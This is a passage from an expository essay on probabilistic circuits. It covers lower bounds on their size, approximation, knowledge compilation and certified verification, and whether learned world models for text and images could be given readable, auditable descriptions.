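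When *m* = 100, each of the 99 points other than the root has 99 possible parents, which makes 9,801 options. In each product, one function determines the parents of a group of at least 33 points and the other determines the parents of the remaining points. If *i* belongs to one group and *j* to the other, the product cannot allow both "*j* is the parent of *i*" and "*i* is the parent of *j*", since they would form a loop. There are at least 33 × 66 = 2,178 such pairs, and each eliminates at least one option, which leaves at most 7,623 options, or 77 per point on average. A product allows the most combinations when every point has the same number of options, so it covers at most 77^99 trees. There are 100^98 trees, so the circuit needs at least 100^98 / 77^99 products, or about 1.7 billion.

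| Points | Bound for edge variables, from Martens and Medabalimi | Bound for parent variables, from the count above |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.002 | 1.7 × 10^9 |
| 200 | 1.005 | 7 × 10^19 |
| 1,000 | 1.02 | 3 × 10^106 |

The minimum size also grows no faster than exponentially. A smooth and decomposable circuit can build the trees on each set of points from the trees on smaller sets, using about 3^m nodes times a polynomial in *m*. The minimum lies between the count in the table and the size of this construction.

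A distribution over 99 variables, each with 99 possible values, needs a circuit too large for anyone to read in full. With 155 points, the circuit must have more than 10^15 nodes, and with 200, no computer could store it. An exact circuit for this distribution is therefore too large to read but small enough to build only within a fairly narrow range.

The better constant doesn't transfer to Martens and Medabalimi's original distribution, in which one variable represents an edge in both directions. Jukna and Seiwert needed a different argument for undirected trees. They show that monotone circuits for the spanning-tree polynomial, which is ab + ac + bc for the triangle, have size 2^Ω(√m), with an unspecified constant in the exponent. This bound also applies to probabilistic circuits. An input node for an edge has one value if the edge is present and another if it is absent. Replacing presence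 with the edge's letter and absence with 1 turns the probabilistic circuit into a monotone circuit for the polynomial and increases its size by at most a constant factor. But the bound grows more slowly than Martens and Medabalimi's bound of 2^(m/30240) for the same distribution.

Jukna's survey contains a shorter proof for rooted trees, but the proof undercounts the trees that share a given set of edges, so it doesn't establish the sharper constant it appears to offer. For four points, its formula allows at most 3 trees in which a particular point has the root as its parent, but there are 8. Jerrum and Snir prove the exponential bound for rooted trees separately, so this error doesn't affect it.

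Chattopadhyay and colleagues also strengthen the directed result by making the bound exponential in the number of possible edges. In the complete graph, that number grows with the square of *m*, so a bound of 2^Ω(m) is exponential only in its square root. They restrict the trees to a sparse network in which every point has the same fixed number of neighbours and every large group of points is well connected to the rest. The number of possible edges is then proportional to *m*, and monotone circuits still need size 2^Ω(m).

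### Circuits that can subtract

All these bounds depend on the absence of subtraction. Chattopadhyay and colleagues note that circuits with negative numbers can compute the directed spanning-tree polynomial in polynomial size, because they can evaluate the determinant. The bounds also have a counterpart in algorithm design. If additions become minimums and multiplications become additions, a circuit for the spanning-tree polynomial becomes a procedure for finding a minimum-weight spanning tree. Jukna and Seiwert show that procedures using only minimum and addition take exponentially many steps, although Kruskal's algorithm, which sorts the edges by weight, takes about m² log m steps. According to *Sorting Can Exponentially Speed Up Pure Dynamic Programming* (2020), also allowing subtraction reduces the exponential number of steps to order m³.

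A probabilistic generating circuit uses subtraction to represent a probability distribution. It computes a polynomial with one term for every possible state, and each term's coefficient is that state's probability. For the triangle, this polynomial is (ab + ac + bc)/3. The circuit's intermediate values may be negative, but it still gives exact marginals in polynomial time. The determinant therefore provides a polynomial-size generating circuit for the spanning-tree distribution. This is the more compact tractable model that Martens and Medabalimi suspected might exist, at least for their own example.

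Unlike ordinary probabilistic circuits, generating circuits can use negative numbers and don't have to be decomposable. *The Limits of Tractable Marginalization* (Broadrick, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) points out that the known small circuits for determinants produce intermediate terms in which a variable occurs twice, like the b² in the triangle. Decomposability forbids such terms. It is an open problem whether a decomposable circuit of polynomial size can compute the determinant, even with negative weights.

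Squared circuits, whose outputs are squared to give probabilities, also allow negative weights. Wang and Van den Broeck compare them with structured-decomposable circuits whose weights are non-negative, and neither type is always smaller. Loconte and colleagues had already found distributions that have small squared circuits but need exponentially large circuits with non-negative weights. Wang and Van den Broeck prove that the reverse also happens. In their example, the probability of each state is proportional to 1 plus the binary number formed by its variables. A circuit with non-negative weights can represent this as a short sum: 1, plus 1 if the first variable is on, plus 2 if the second is on, plus 4 if the third is on, and so on. A squared circuit must compute a square root of each of these numbers. Square roots of different primes cannot be obtained from each other by adding and multiplying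 by fractions, so the circuit cannot build them all from a few shared parts.

These theorems don't decide whether squared circuits can represent the spanning-tree distribution compactly. A small squared circuit for it would be significant, because it would expand into a decomposable circuit with negative weights that is at most quadratically larger. Wang and Van den Broeck propose summing several squares, which includes monotone and squared circuits as special cases and is strictly more compact than either.

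### What the extra properties cost

Requiring structured decomposability can make a circuit far larger. One example uses 1,000 binary variables and three different ways of dividing them into 500 pairs. Drawing a sample means picking one of the three pairings at random, recording the choice in an extra variable, and giving both members of each pair the same random bit. A decomposable circuit can represent this distribution with a separate branch for each pairing, using about 10,500 edges in all.

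A structured-decomposable circuit must use one vtree for all three branches. Some block of this tree contains between a third and two thirds of the variables. If the pairings are well mixed, any such block separates the members of many pairs in at least one pairing. When it separates *k* pairs, the circuit must track 2^k combinations of shared bits, which takes at least that many nodes. For randomly chosen pairings, *k* grows in proportion to the number of variables.

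Requiring determinism can increase circuit size just as much. Leland and Choi's result, which also covers approximate circuits, uses a grid of *n* × *n* binary cells. Call a row good if its number of ones is divisible by 3, and define good columns likewise. A grid qualifies if it has an odd number of good rows or an odd number of good columns. A decomposable circuit of size O(n²) can represent a distribution over the qualifying grids, with one branch that checks the rows and another that checks the columns. This circuit isn't deterministic, because many grids pass both checks and give both branches a non-zero value.

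Leland and Choi measure error by total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. They prove that any deterministic and decomposable circuit within about 1/16 of this distribution has size 2^Ω(n). The proof discards the states to which the approximate circuit gives very little probability. The remaining states differ from the set of qualifying grids on fewer than a quarter of all grids. A deterministic circuit divides its states into non-overlapping products, and the number of products is at most the circuit's size. Sauerhoff had already proved that matching the qualifying grids this closely takes exponentially many such products.

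The required circuit size depends heavily on the permitted error. A circuit that checks only the rows is small and deterministic, and for large grids its distance from the target is about 1/4. As the permitted error falls from 1/4 to 1/16, the required size goes from polynomial to exponential.

Leland and Choi's example concerns only how much requiring determinism increases circuit size. It does not show that tractable marginals require a large circuit, because the target distribution has a small decomposable circuit by construction.

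### Whether approximation helps

A world model doesn't have to be exact to be useful, so a size bound that applied only to exact circuits would have little practical importance. Martens and Medabalimi's theorem goes slightly further by also ruling out a sequence of small circuits that come arbitrarily close to the spanning-tree distribution. It does not rule out a small circuit at some fixed distance from that distribution, such as 0.01.

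A second result by Chattopadhyay and colleagues shows that an exact bound can imply very little about approximation. Suppose every point except the root picks a parent independently and uniformly at random, possibly itself. The choices form a tree with probability 1/m. This distribution has a tiny circuit, with one sum for each point and one product. Now suppose the distribution is changed so that every tree is 1 + ε times as likely as every other outcome. They prove that representing the new distribution exactly takes a monotone circuit of size 2^Ω(m), even if ε is exponentially small in m.

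The total variation distance between the two distributions is less than ε/m, so they are almost indistinguishable. With 100 points and an ε of 0.01, no event's probability differs between them by as much as 0.0001. In this case, any exact circuit must be exponentially large, even though a very accurate approximation fits on one page.

Leland and Choi also prove a more general result that covers every model with tractable marginals, not only circuits. For any fixed error below 1/4 in total variation distance, it is NP-hard to construct such a model that approximates an arbitrary given distribution to within that error. A fast method for doing this would therefore also give fast solutions to many problems for which no fast method is known.

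The argument starts from the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables satisfies it. Leland and Choi add a new variable *Y* and build a larger formula that is true exactly when either *Y* is true and the original formula holds, or *Y* is false and all the original variables are true. They take the uniform distribution over the assignments that satisfy this larger formula. If the original formula has no solution, the only such assignment has *Y* false, so *Y* is true with probability 0. If it has at least one solution, at least half of the assignments have *Y* true, so the probability is at least 1/2. A model with an error below 1/4 must give *Y* a probability below 1/4 in the first case and above 1/4 in the second, so a single marginal query would reveal whether the original formula has a solution.

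This argument concerns how hard it is to find the model. Leland and Choi also conclude that polynomial-size smooth and decomposable circuits cannot approximate all distributions in this way unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem with quickly checkable solutions is also quickly solvable. The reduction alone doesn't establish that claim about size, because every formula could have a small approximate model even if no fast procedure could find it. The difference may hardly matter to an AI developer, who can't use a model that can't be found. But the argument about readability depends on the models being large, and a model can be hard to find without being large.

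Approximation also has a weakness that matters for audits. A circuit can be a good approximation overall and still be badly wrong about rare disasters, because a small total variation distance limits the absolute error in a probability but not the relative error. If the distance is 0.01, an event with a true probability of one in a million could have a probability of nearly 0.01 in the model, about ten thousand times too high, or a probability of zero. Leland and Choi prove that good relative accuracy on all marginals implies a small total variation distance, but not the other way round.

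### Tractable distributions beyond the known circuits

Circuits with subtraction can represent the spanning-tree distribution compactly by computing a determinant. Broadrick and colleagues show that, if a standard conjecture is true, such circuits cannot compactly represent every distribution with tractable marginals. They define a class of circuits that includes smooth and decomposable circuits, generating circuits and the other known models with tractable marginals. Circuits in this class may subtract and may repeat variables in intermediate terms, but no term of the final polynomial may repeat a variable. The definition also requires a fast procedure that constructs the circuit for any given number of variables.

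Every model in this class can compute the probability that exactly *k* of the variables equal 1, whatever other values are fixed, which is harder than computing an ordinary marginal. In the navigation example, this is the probability that exactly twelve streets are jammed. Broadrick and colleagues looked for a distribution with tractable marginals for which this probability is hard to compute, since such a distribution could not belong to the class.

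The example is the uniform distribution over assignments that satisfy a set of parity constraints, each of which requires an odd number of the variables in a short list to equal 1. There are *n* main variables. Each ordered triple of them has a switch variable and a balancing variable, which always has the opposite value to the switch. For each triple, one constraint covers the three main variables and their switch.

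Marginals are easy to compute because parity constraints are linear equations in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. After fixing any set of variables, a computer can solve the remaining equations by the elimination method from school algebra. If the equations contradict each other, there are no solutions. Otherwise there are 2^f solutions, where *f* is the number of variables the equations leave free.

Counting solutions with a given number of ones is much harder. Fixing a switch at 0 imposes a parity constraint on its three main variables. Leaving it free imposes no constraint on them, because the switch can take whichever value satisfies the equation. A user can therefore encode any collection of three-variable parity constraints by fixing the right switches. Each switch and its balancing variable together contribute exactly one 1, for a total of n³, so a solution with *k* + n³ ones has exactly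 *k* ones among the main variables. Earlier work showed that counting such solutions is #P-hard. An efficiently constructible circuit for the distribution would therefore solve every problem in #P in polynomial time. The conjecture that this is impossible, written FP ≠ #P, is unproven but widely believed, and it follows from P ≠ NP.

Broadrick and colleagues' result covers nearly every tractable model in use, whereas Martens and Medabalimi's spanning-tree theorem excludes only one type of circuit. But the broader result is weaker in two ways. It relies on the conjecture, while the spanning-tree theorem assumes nothing unproven. It also excludes only circuits that a fast procedure can construct, so a small circuit that no fast procedure can produce could in principle exist.

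They also prove a result in the opposite direction, which bears on whether a tractable world model has to be a circuit. Suppose a model must handle uncertain evidence, such as an unreliable witness's report that triples the odds of rain. Answering marginal queries with arbitrary evidence of this kind amounts to evaluating the distribution's polynomial at arbitrary points. If an idealised computer that handles real numbers exactly can do this in polynomial time, the distribution also has a polynomial-size circuit. Whether the same holds for ordinary computers is an open question. The circuit may use subtraction and need not be decomposable, so even the idealised result gives no reason to think that a tractable world model must have the form to which the spanning-tree bound applies.

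### What it would take to apply the bounds to a world model

Each lower bound proves that some distributions have no small circuit of a certain type. To apply one to a world model, someone would have to show that fixing some variables of the world's distribution and summing over others produces one of these hard distributions. The two distributions need not look alike as a whole, because these operations never make a smooth and decomposable circuit larger. If one specialised question about the world produced the directed spanning-tree distribution on 100 points in this way, an exact circuit of this type for the entire world would need at least 1.7 billion nodes, however simple everything else was.

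An approximate model can avoid the size lower bounds more easily. If the hard part of the world matters only in situations with a total probability of 0.001, a circuit can get that part completely wrong and still be within a total variation distance of 0.001. Whether that error is acceptable depends on what happens in those situations.

The bounds are also asymptotic. A bound such as 2^Ω(n) describes how size grows with n, and without the constant it implies nothing about a model with a particular number of variables. For trees on 100 points, one constant gave a bound of 1.002 and another gave 1.7 billion.

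Finally, each bound applies only to a specific type of model. For smooth and decomposable circuits with non-negative weights, some distributions provably need enormous circuits, including some whose marginals are easy to compute. But no such bound can hold for all tractable models of the spanning-tree distribution, because the determinant gives a small tractable model of it.

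## Short descriptions of distributions that have no small circuit

A lower bound on circuit size applies to only one language for describing distributions. People can read a distribution in any language that states it clearly, so the bound rules out a readable description only if descriptions in every other language must be comparably long. This condition fails for the spanning-tree distribution. Smooth and decomposable circuits for it grow exponentially with the number of points *m*, but one sentence, whose length does not grow with *m*, defines it exactly: every set of edges that connects all *m* points without forming a loop has the same probability, and every other set has probability zero.

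This distribution also has a short recipe for exact marginals. It is a determinantal point process, a family studied in *On the Relationship Between Probabilistic Circuits and Determinantal Point Processes* (Zhang, Holtzen and Van den Broeck, 2020). In this family, a single table of numbers, called the kernel, fixes every probability. To find the probability that certain variables all equal 1, a user takes the kernel's rows and columns for those variables and computes the determinant.

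For spanning trees on m = 100 points, the kernel has 4,950 rows and 4,950 columns, one for each possible edge, but a short rule gives every entry. The points are numbered, and each edge is directed from its lower-numbered point to its higher-numbered one. The entry for an edge with itself is 2/m. For two different edges that share a point, the entry is 1/m if both leave or both enter that point, and −1/m if one enters and the other leaves. Every other entry is 0.

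A particular edge is therefore present with probability 2/100 = 0.02. Two edges are both present with probability 0.02² − 0.01² = 0.0003 if they share a point, and 0.02² = 0.0004 if they don't. Computing these probabilities doesn't require an exponentially large circuit.

The lengths differ partly because a circuit lists every step of a calculation separately, while a definition or a program can state a rule once and apply it many times. This matters even for circuits that can subtract. *Probabilistic Generating Circuits* (Zhang, Juba and Van den Broeck, 2021) proves that a generating circuit of size O(n^4) can represent any determinantal point process over *n* binary variables. Kirchhoff's determinant for 100 points has 99 rows, so the algorithm used in the paper would take on the order of 99^4 steps, or about 100 million. Theorists would call that circuit small, but the one-sentence definition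 is much easier to read.

Readers can learn exactly what the model is from the sentence, but they still have to calculate much of what follows from it. For example, a random spanning tree on 100 points has, on average, about 37 points with only one edge, which few readers would guess from the definition.

### A small model that is hard to read

Some small models are much less readable, such as a hidden Markov model of text, the kind Ctrl-G uses, with 1,000 hidden states. Its table of probabilities for moving from one state to the next has one million entries and takes up about four megabytes. For sequences of 100 words, the corresponding circuit has roughly 100 million edges, because each of the 99 moves uses the whole table. An ordinary computer can evaluate it in about a second. The circuit grows only in proportion to the length of the sequence, so it is small by the standards of the lower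 bounds.

A person who reads the table might learn that state 417 leads to state 802 with probability 0.013. The state numbers are arbitrary, since renumbering the states gives the same distribution. Looking at the words each state tends to produce would help the reader interpret it. A state that mostly produces the names of weekdays is easy to label, but one that produces "of", "seven" and "blue" may not be.

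A small circuit is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for readability. Description length isn't a reliable measure of readability either, because compressing a text makes it shorter but harder to read. A readable description has to be short enough to read and has to use concepts that people have or can learn.

### Why most functions have no short description

A more general argument for pessimism applies to every language. Textbooks usually credit it to Claude Shannon, who applied it to electrical switching circuits in 1949. A Boolean function of *n* variables gives a yes or no answer for each of 2^n inputs, so there are 2^(2^n) functions. With three variables, there are 8 inputs and 256 functions. With thirty, there are about a billion inputs and 2^1,073,741,824 functions.

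There are far fewer short descriptions than functions. Every description can be written as a string of bits, and there are fewer than 2^(L+1) strings of at most *L* bits. A complete table of answers for thirty variables takes 2^30 bits, or about 134 megabytes. There are fewer than 2^(2^30 − 99) strings at least 100 bits shorter than the table, so even this tiny saving is possible for fewer than one function in 2^99 (about 6 × 10^29).

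We can count circuits in the same way. A two-input logic gate can perform 16 operations, and each input can come from any variable or gate, so there are at most (16(s + n)²)^s circuits with *s* gates and *n* variables. For 30 variables and 20 million gates, this is about 2 to the power of 1.05 billion, a negligible fraction of all functions of 30 variables. Almost every such function therefore needs more than 20 million gates. The argument extends to probability distributions, because every function that outputs 1 for at least one input defines a uniform distribution over the inputs for which it outputs 1.

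The calculation compares two totals without considering any particular function. Almost all of the 2^(2^4950) functions of 4,950 variables lack a short description, but the one that recognises spanning trees on 100 points can be described in one sentence. Any distribution that somebody can define on a page is also an exception.

A pessimist who applied the argument to the world would have to assume that the world's distribution is like one chosen at random from all possible distributions. The success of machine learning is evidence against this, because if the answers in a table follow no pattern, seeing some of them gives a learner no information about the rest.

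### Compiling a readable source into a circuit

In knowledge compilation, a person writes or reads a compact source model, such as a Bayesian network or a probabilistic program, and a compiler turns it into a large circuit that answers queries quickly. *Proof Systems Based on Structured Circuits* (Berkholz and Micun, 2026) describes the field's aim as finding succinct formats that still allow efficient operations, from counting solutions to testing whether two functions are equal. People need to understand the source model rather than the circuit, which only has to be tractable.

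Van den Broeck and Choi illustrate the method with a Bayesian network of four binary variables, in which D influences C, and C influences both A and B. For each value of C, the compiler first builds a sum node for A and another for B, weighted by the network's probabilities, and combines them in a product node that also has an input for that value of C. It then builds two weighted sums of the same two products, one for each value of D. The network has seven free probabilities, and the finished circuit has 24 edges. For tree-shaped networks like this one, the circuit grows in proportion to the number of variables.

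The circuit for a grid grows much faster. Consider a city with *k* rows of *k* junctions, where the probability that a junction is jammed depends only on whether its northern and western neighbours are jammed. If every junction follows the same rule and any neighbour outside the grid counts as clear, the description needs only four probabilities, one for each combination of the neighbours' states.

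A simple compiler works through the junctions row by row. At each one it must track the last *k* junctions, because later probabilities depend on them, and *k* junctions have 2^k combinations. For each combination it builds one sum node and one product node, each with two inputs, so there are four edges per combination and about 4 × k² × 2^k edges altogether.

| Junctions per side | Junctions in total | Probabilities in the source | Edges in the circuit |
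|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 4 | 3,200 |
| 10 | 100 | 4 | about 410,000 |
| 20 | 400 | 4 | 1.7 × 10^9 |
| 30 | 900 | 4 | 3.9 × 10^12 |

Even if every junction had its own four probabilities, the source for the largest grid would contain only 3,600 numbers. The growth follows a general rule, cited by Van den Broeck and Choi, that exact inference takes computation proportional to the number of variables times 2^w, where *w* is the treewidth. Treewidth measures how far a network is from being a tree, and a grid with *k* junctions per side has treewidth *k*. They put the practical limit for exact answers at a treewidth of about 20. The table shows what this simple compiler produces, and a better one might find smaller circuits for some choices of the probabilities.

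The compiled circuit also has an advantage over the hidden Markov model, because the source gives every node a meaning. Each sum node represents the distribution of the remaining junctions given a particular state of the last *k* junctions, so an auditor can look up which junctions and which state a node stands for.

### Proving that the circuit matches the source

People can learn about the circuit by reading its source only if the compiler worked correctly. Compilers are complicated, and nobody can check a circuit with a billion edges by eye. *Certified Knowledge Compilation with Application to Formally Verified Model Counting* (Bryant, Nawrocki and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that produces a proof that the circuit and its source agree, and a much simpler program that checks the proof.

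Their source is a logical formula, a list of conditions that must all hold. Many methods for Bayesian networks use such formulas with weights attached to the variables, so that the solutions' weights add up to a probability. The proof must show that the same assignments satisfy the formula and the circuit. The checker also confirms that the circuit is decomposable and deterministic, which ensures that a single pass counts the solutions correctly. Users don't have to trust the compiler or the program that writes the proof, because the checker will reject a faulty proof.

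Bryant and colleagues found that an earlier proof-checking framework could accept an incorrect circuit, because one of its programs checked only that each new condition left the formula solvable. For three binary variables, the condition "x1 or x3" has six solutions. Adding "x2 or not x3" leaves only four, but passes the check because the formula is still solvable. To avoid such mistakes, they proved their own rules sound in Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, and used it to write a verified checker.

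Bryant and colleagues tested the method on 180 formulas from a 2022 competition, the largest of which had about 2.75 million conditions. The compiler finished 123 within 4,000 seconds. They completed and checked full proofs for 111 of these, and validating a circuit typically took 12.5 times as long as compiling it. For seven more, they proved only that every assignment satisfying the circuit solves the formula, so the circuits may omit some solutions. None of the four circuits with more than a billion non-input nodes and edges combined received a full proof. The circuit for the grid with 20 junctions per side would exceed that size.

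The figure of 111 comes from a faster checker written in C, which nobody had formally verified. Fichte and Szeider (2026), in *count-catcher*, later found that this checker reported the wrong number of solutions for 7 of 91 certificates, an error they could fix by changing one line. They also found that the verified checker depended on two unproved statements, which they then proved. Their own tool produced Lean theorems about the number of solutions for 96 of the 180 formulas, or 104 with longer time limits. These theorems still depend on Lean's compiler and runtime working correctly.

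Fichte and Szeider also show how much longer certificates can be than a readable definition. A Latin square is a grid in which every row and column contains each symbol exactly once. Its definition is about two lines of Lean. To prove that there are 108,776,032,459,082,956,800 Latin squares of order 8, they combined 737 certified counts, whose certificates totaled 7.9 terabytes and took about 90 hours to check. A person had to write and prove the link between the definition and the formulas. This link and the code that splits up the problem total 983 lines of Lean. Anyone who trusts Lean can rely on the result after reading the definition and the theorem, without opening the certificates.

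These tests covered logical formulas and, for some of Bryant and colleagues' problems, weighted counts. None involved a world model, and a certificate would not show that a source describes the world correctly.

### When a model comes without a source

The pessimist can reply that learning a world model from data, unlike knowledge compilation, doesn't start with a readable source. The spanning-tree distribution is easy to describe because mathematicians started with the description. A learner would see only samples, each a long list of edges, and would have to discover the rule. Martens and Medabalimi leave open whether other deep models could learn such a distribution in practice. A learned model can always be described by its training program and data, but the data may be far too long to read.

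This objection is serious, and it could be right in two ways. First, there may be no readable source. If a world model contains a billion largely unrelated facts, any accurate description has to include nearly all of them.

A short source can also exist without anyone being able to find it. Suppose a modern cipher uses a 256-bit key to produce a million bits that look random, and a distribution gives this one sequence probability 1. Its circuit is very simple, a single product node with a million inputs. A page of code and the key describe the same distribution, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the key from the bits. Natural data are unlikely to be as hard to decode as a cipher.

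One readable source that reproduces a large learned model would refute the pessimist's claim that no such source exists for that model. Proving the claim would be much harder. Gregory Chaitin showed in the 1970s that any consistent formal system has a limit beyond which it cannot prove that a particular string has no shorter description. For the usual axioms of mathematics, that limit is tiny compared with a large learned model. A proof could still rule out short descriptions in a restricted language, as the circuit bounds do, but evidence about readable descriptions in general will have to come from attempts to find them.

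To test whether natural data have a readable source of a given length, researchers could first write readable models of various sizes, train circuits on data drawn from them, and ask another team to recover readable sources from the circuits. Since a source exists in every case, failures would measure how hard the search is. The team could then apply the same methods to circuits trained on natural data. If it regularly recovered thousand-page sources the researchers had written but found nothing comparable for natural data, that would be evidence that those data have no readable source of that length.

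Checking a proposed source would be easier than finding one if the source compiles to a circuit of manageable size. For logical circuits that are decomposable and deterministic, Bryant and colleagues describe a test that assigns the same random numbers to the variables of both circuits and compares the results. Equivalent circuits always give the same result, while different ones give different results more than half the time, so forty independent rounds would miss a difference less than once in a trillion tests. A source recovered from a learned model will usually match the model only approximately. Researchers can measure the mismatch by computing the exact divergence between the two distributions if both circuits are deterministic and follow the same vtree.

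The experiment would also have to test people, because a source can match the model and still be unreadable. Readers new to the model could use the source to predict its answers to new questions. Researchers could then shorten the source in stages and measure how much each cut reduces accuracy. If a thousand pages preserved almost all of the model's accuracy, the remaining disagreement would be about the cases those pages get wrong.

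## Whether natural data require very large circuits

Martens and Medabalimi's theorem does not establish whether text, images or traffic have anything in common with the spanning-tree distribution. Their kind of proof needs an exact definition of the distribution, but people know natural distributions only through samples. The evidence therefore comes from how well large circuits predict new data and from measurements of how strongly one part of the data depends on another.

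Martens and Medabalimi accept that a distribution with intractable marginals might be difficult or even impossible to learn. If so, the hardest distributions would rarely matter in practice. Text fits this view poorly, because language models learn a great deal about it by predicting the next word, which doesn't require tractable marginals. People can therefore learn a distribution fairly well without knowing whether it has a small circuit.

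### Structure that keeps circuits small

The compiled circuit for the traffic grid grew exponentially with treewidth. Treewidth depends on which variables affect each other directly, but not on whether the rule relating them is simple. For example, suppose an alarm sounds if at least one of 30 sensors fires. In a Bayesian network the alarm has 30 parents, so the treewidth is 30 and a full table for the alarm has 2^30 rows. A smooth and decomposable circuit for the same distribution needs only 265 edges. One branch covers the case where no sensor fires and the alarm stays silent. The other covers the cases where the alarm sounds, by going through the sensors in order until it reaches one that has fired. The remaining sensors can then take any value, so the circuit treats them as independent.

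Mark Chavira and Adnan Darwiche developed compilers in the 2000s that exploit regularities of this kind. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) notes that compiled circuits grow exponentially with the input formula in the worst case, but that scalability in practice depends on the problem's structure and the accuracy needed. An exponential worst case is therefore weak evidence about any particular domain. But the alarm circuit is small because somebody knew the rule, and a learning algorithm has to discover such rules from data.

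### The largest learned circuits

For text, the largest circuits are hidden Markov models, whose full table of transition probabilities has h² entries for *h* hidden states. Zhang, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Probabilistic Circuits via Monarch Matrices*, replaced this table with a sparse structure. The states are arranged in a square, and each transition takes two steps, first within a column and then within a row. Any state can still reach any other, but the number of weights falls from h² to about 2h^1.5. With 10,000 states, the model needs 2 million weights instead of 100 million.

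This allowed them to increase the number of hidden states from 32,768 to 524,288. The model with more states predicts text better and has fewer transition weights, roughly 800 million compared with about a billion. It uses the same weights at every step, so its circuit for a passage of 256 characters has about 200 billion edges.

Zhang and colleagues compared their circuits with other circuits and with neural networks. Lower scores are better throughout.

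| Data and measure | Comparison circuit | Monarch circuit | Best neural model compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| text8, bits per character | 1.69 | 1.57 | at most 1.47 |
| One Billion Word, perplexity | 320.78 | 190.34 | at most 40.24 |
| ImageNet at 32 × 32, bits per colour value | 5.08 | 4.62 | 3.72 |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64, bits per colour value | 5.05 | 4.33 | 3.40 |

The circuits come close to the neural models on text8, which contains only lower-case letters and spaces. They do much worse on One Billion Word, which has a vocabulary of 8,192 word pieces, or tokens. Perplexity is the number of equally likely tokens that would be as hard to predict, and the gap in perplexity amounts to at least 2.2 bits per token, or about 287 bits over a passage of 128 tokens. For images, part of the gap may arise because the researchers modelled each 8 × 8 patch separately, so the circuits could not use one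 patch to predict the next. The neural models in the table date from 2021 to 2024 and are much smaller than commercial language models.

Many parts of these circuits contribute little. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Dang, Liu and Van den Broeck that many connections in learned circuits carry almost no weight. Dang's team alternated between pruning weak connections and growing new ones. This produced irregular connections, which graphics processors handle poorly, so the circuits couldn't grow very large. The circuits scored 2.60 on text8. In the Monarch model, Zhang and colleagues could ignore up to 90% of the hidden states during a calculation without a significant loss of accuracy. A model with a tenth of the states might still do worse, since different passages may need different states.

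Making circuits larger also brings diminishing returns. In *Latent State Utilization in Probabilistic Circuits*, Shao and Liu (2026) trained circuits with a tree of latent variables on 16 × 16 crops of ImageNet pictures. Going from 16 to 32 states per variable improved the average log-likelihood by 97 nats per image (a nat is about 1.44 bits), but going from 512 to 1,024 improved it by only 13. With 2,048 states, the largest number they tried, the circuit has about 2.4 billion edges.

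These models are enormous for a human reader, but they have far fewer than the 10^30 edges that would make a circuit impossible to store. Their scores also show that they model the data inaccurately. An accurate circuit could be slightly or astronomically larger, depending on why these models are inaccurate.

### Why circuits predict text less well

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Expressivity Boundary of Probabilistic Circuits*, looked for the causes by comparing circuits with Transformers, the type of neural network behind most large language models. They identified one cause in how circuits produce predictions and another in how circuits combine information from earlier in the text.

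A hidden Markov model predicts the next token by taking a weighted average of fixed distributions, one for each hidden state, which makes confident predictions difficult. Each state's distribution can give only one token a probability above one half, so a model with 128 states can give at most 128 different tokens a probability that high. The vocabulary in these experiments had 50,257 tokens. A Transformer instead calculates an unrestricted score for every token and converts the scores into probabilities, so a small internal representation can produce confident predictions for many different tokens.

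Zhao and colleagues tested this by swapping the models' output layers. They gave the hidden Markov model a layer that converts scores into probabilities, and they gave a Transformer a layer that averages fixed distributions. They tried models with 8 to 128 states or dimensions on two collections of text, and smaller ones on predicting the last letter of a word. In every case, the version that used scores did better. The modified hidden Markov model did about as well as a two-layer Transformer on Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text, but worse on a larger sample of Wikipedia articles.

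Some of this improvement may come from extra parameters, since at the largest size the modified hidden Markov model had about 12.9 million parameters and the original had 6.5 million. The modified model is no longer a probabilistic circuit, and the one-pass method for marginals doesn't work for it. Ordinary circuits, however, don't need exponential size to solve the output problem. With one hidden state for each of the 50,257 tokens, a weighted average can produce any distribution over the next token. The largest Monarch model has ten times that many states.

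The other cause is the vtree, which fixes in advance how a structured-decomposable circuit groups the variables, whereas a Transformer can combine different earlier tokens depending on the text. To measure how much a fixed grouping limits a circuit, Zhao and colleagues created sequences in which half the tokens were copies. In one dataset, each random token appeared twice in a row. In the other, the second half of each sequence repeated the first. They trained circuits with two vtrees, one that grouped neighbouring tokens and one that grouped each token in the first half with its copy in the second.

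| Model | Loss on adjacent copies | Loss on distant copies |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit that groups neighbours | 3.158 | 6.297 |
| Circuit that groups distant copies | 6.283 | 3.144 |
| Transformer | 3.018 | 3.018 |

The loss is the average number of nats per token, and lower is better. These numbers fit sequences of 32 tokens with a vocabulary of 512. Guessing a random token from that vocabulary costs ln 512, or 6.24 nats. A model that recognises every copy pays this cost for only 15 of the 31 tokens it has to predict, which gives an average of 3.02. The Transformer therefore did as well as possible, and the circuits with the right layout came close. With the wrong layout, they did no better than guessing. (The paper describes the loss on distant copies as covering only the second half, but a perfect model would then score 0, so the reported figures appear to cover the whole sequence.)

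Natural text contains both kinds of dependence, often in the same sentence. Zhao and colleagues therefore joined circuits with different layouts under a single sum node, which makes the combination decomposable but not structured-decomposable. On a mixture of the two artificial datasets, the loss fell from 6.22 for the best single layout to 5.43 for the combination. On UD-ATIS, a collection of short sentences, it fell from 6.98 to 6.78, or to 6.76 when they trained the whole combination from scratch. On Penn Treebank, the loss stayed at 6.527.

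The artificial result, 5.43, is worse than it should be. A sum node that gives two circuits equal weight assigns every sequence at least half the probability that the better circuit does. This raises the loss by at most ln 2, about 0.69 nats per sequence or 0.02 per token, over that of the better circuit. Combining two circuits as good as the matched ones in the table should therefore give a loss of about 3.2 with the same vocabulary. Even a single layout should reach about 4.7 by doing well on half the sequences. The circuits in this test must have been smaller, less well trained or scored on different data, so 5.43 isn't a limit on what combined circuits can express.

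The Penn Treebank result has a similar weakness. The researchers combined nine layouts, but each circuit had only 8 components per node, compared with thousands of hidden states in the large circuits above. Adding layouts may do little for circuits this small.

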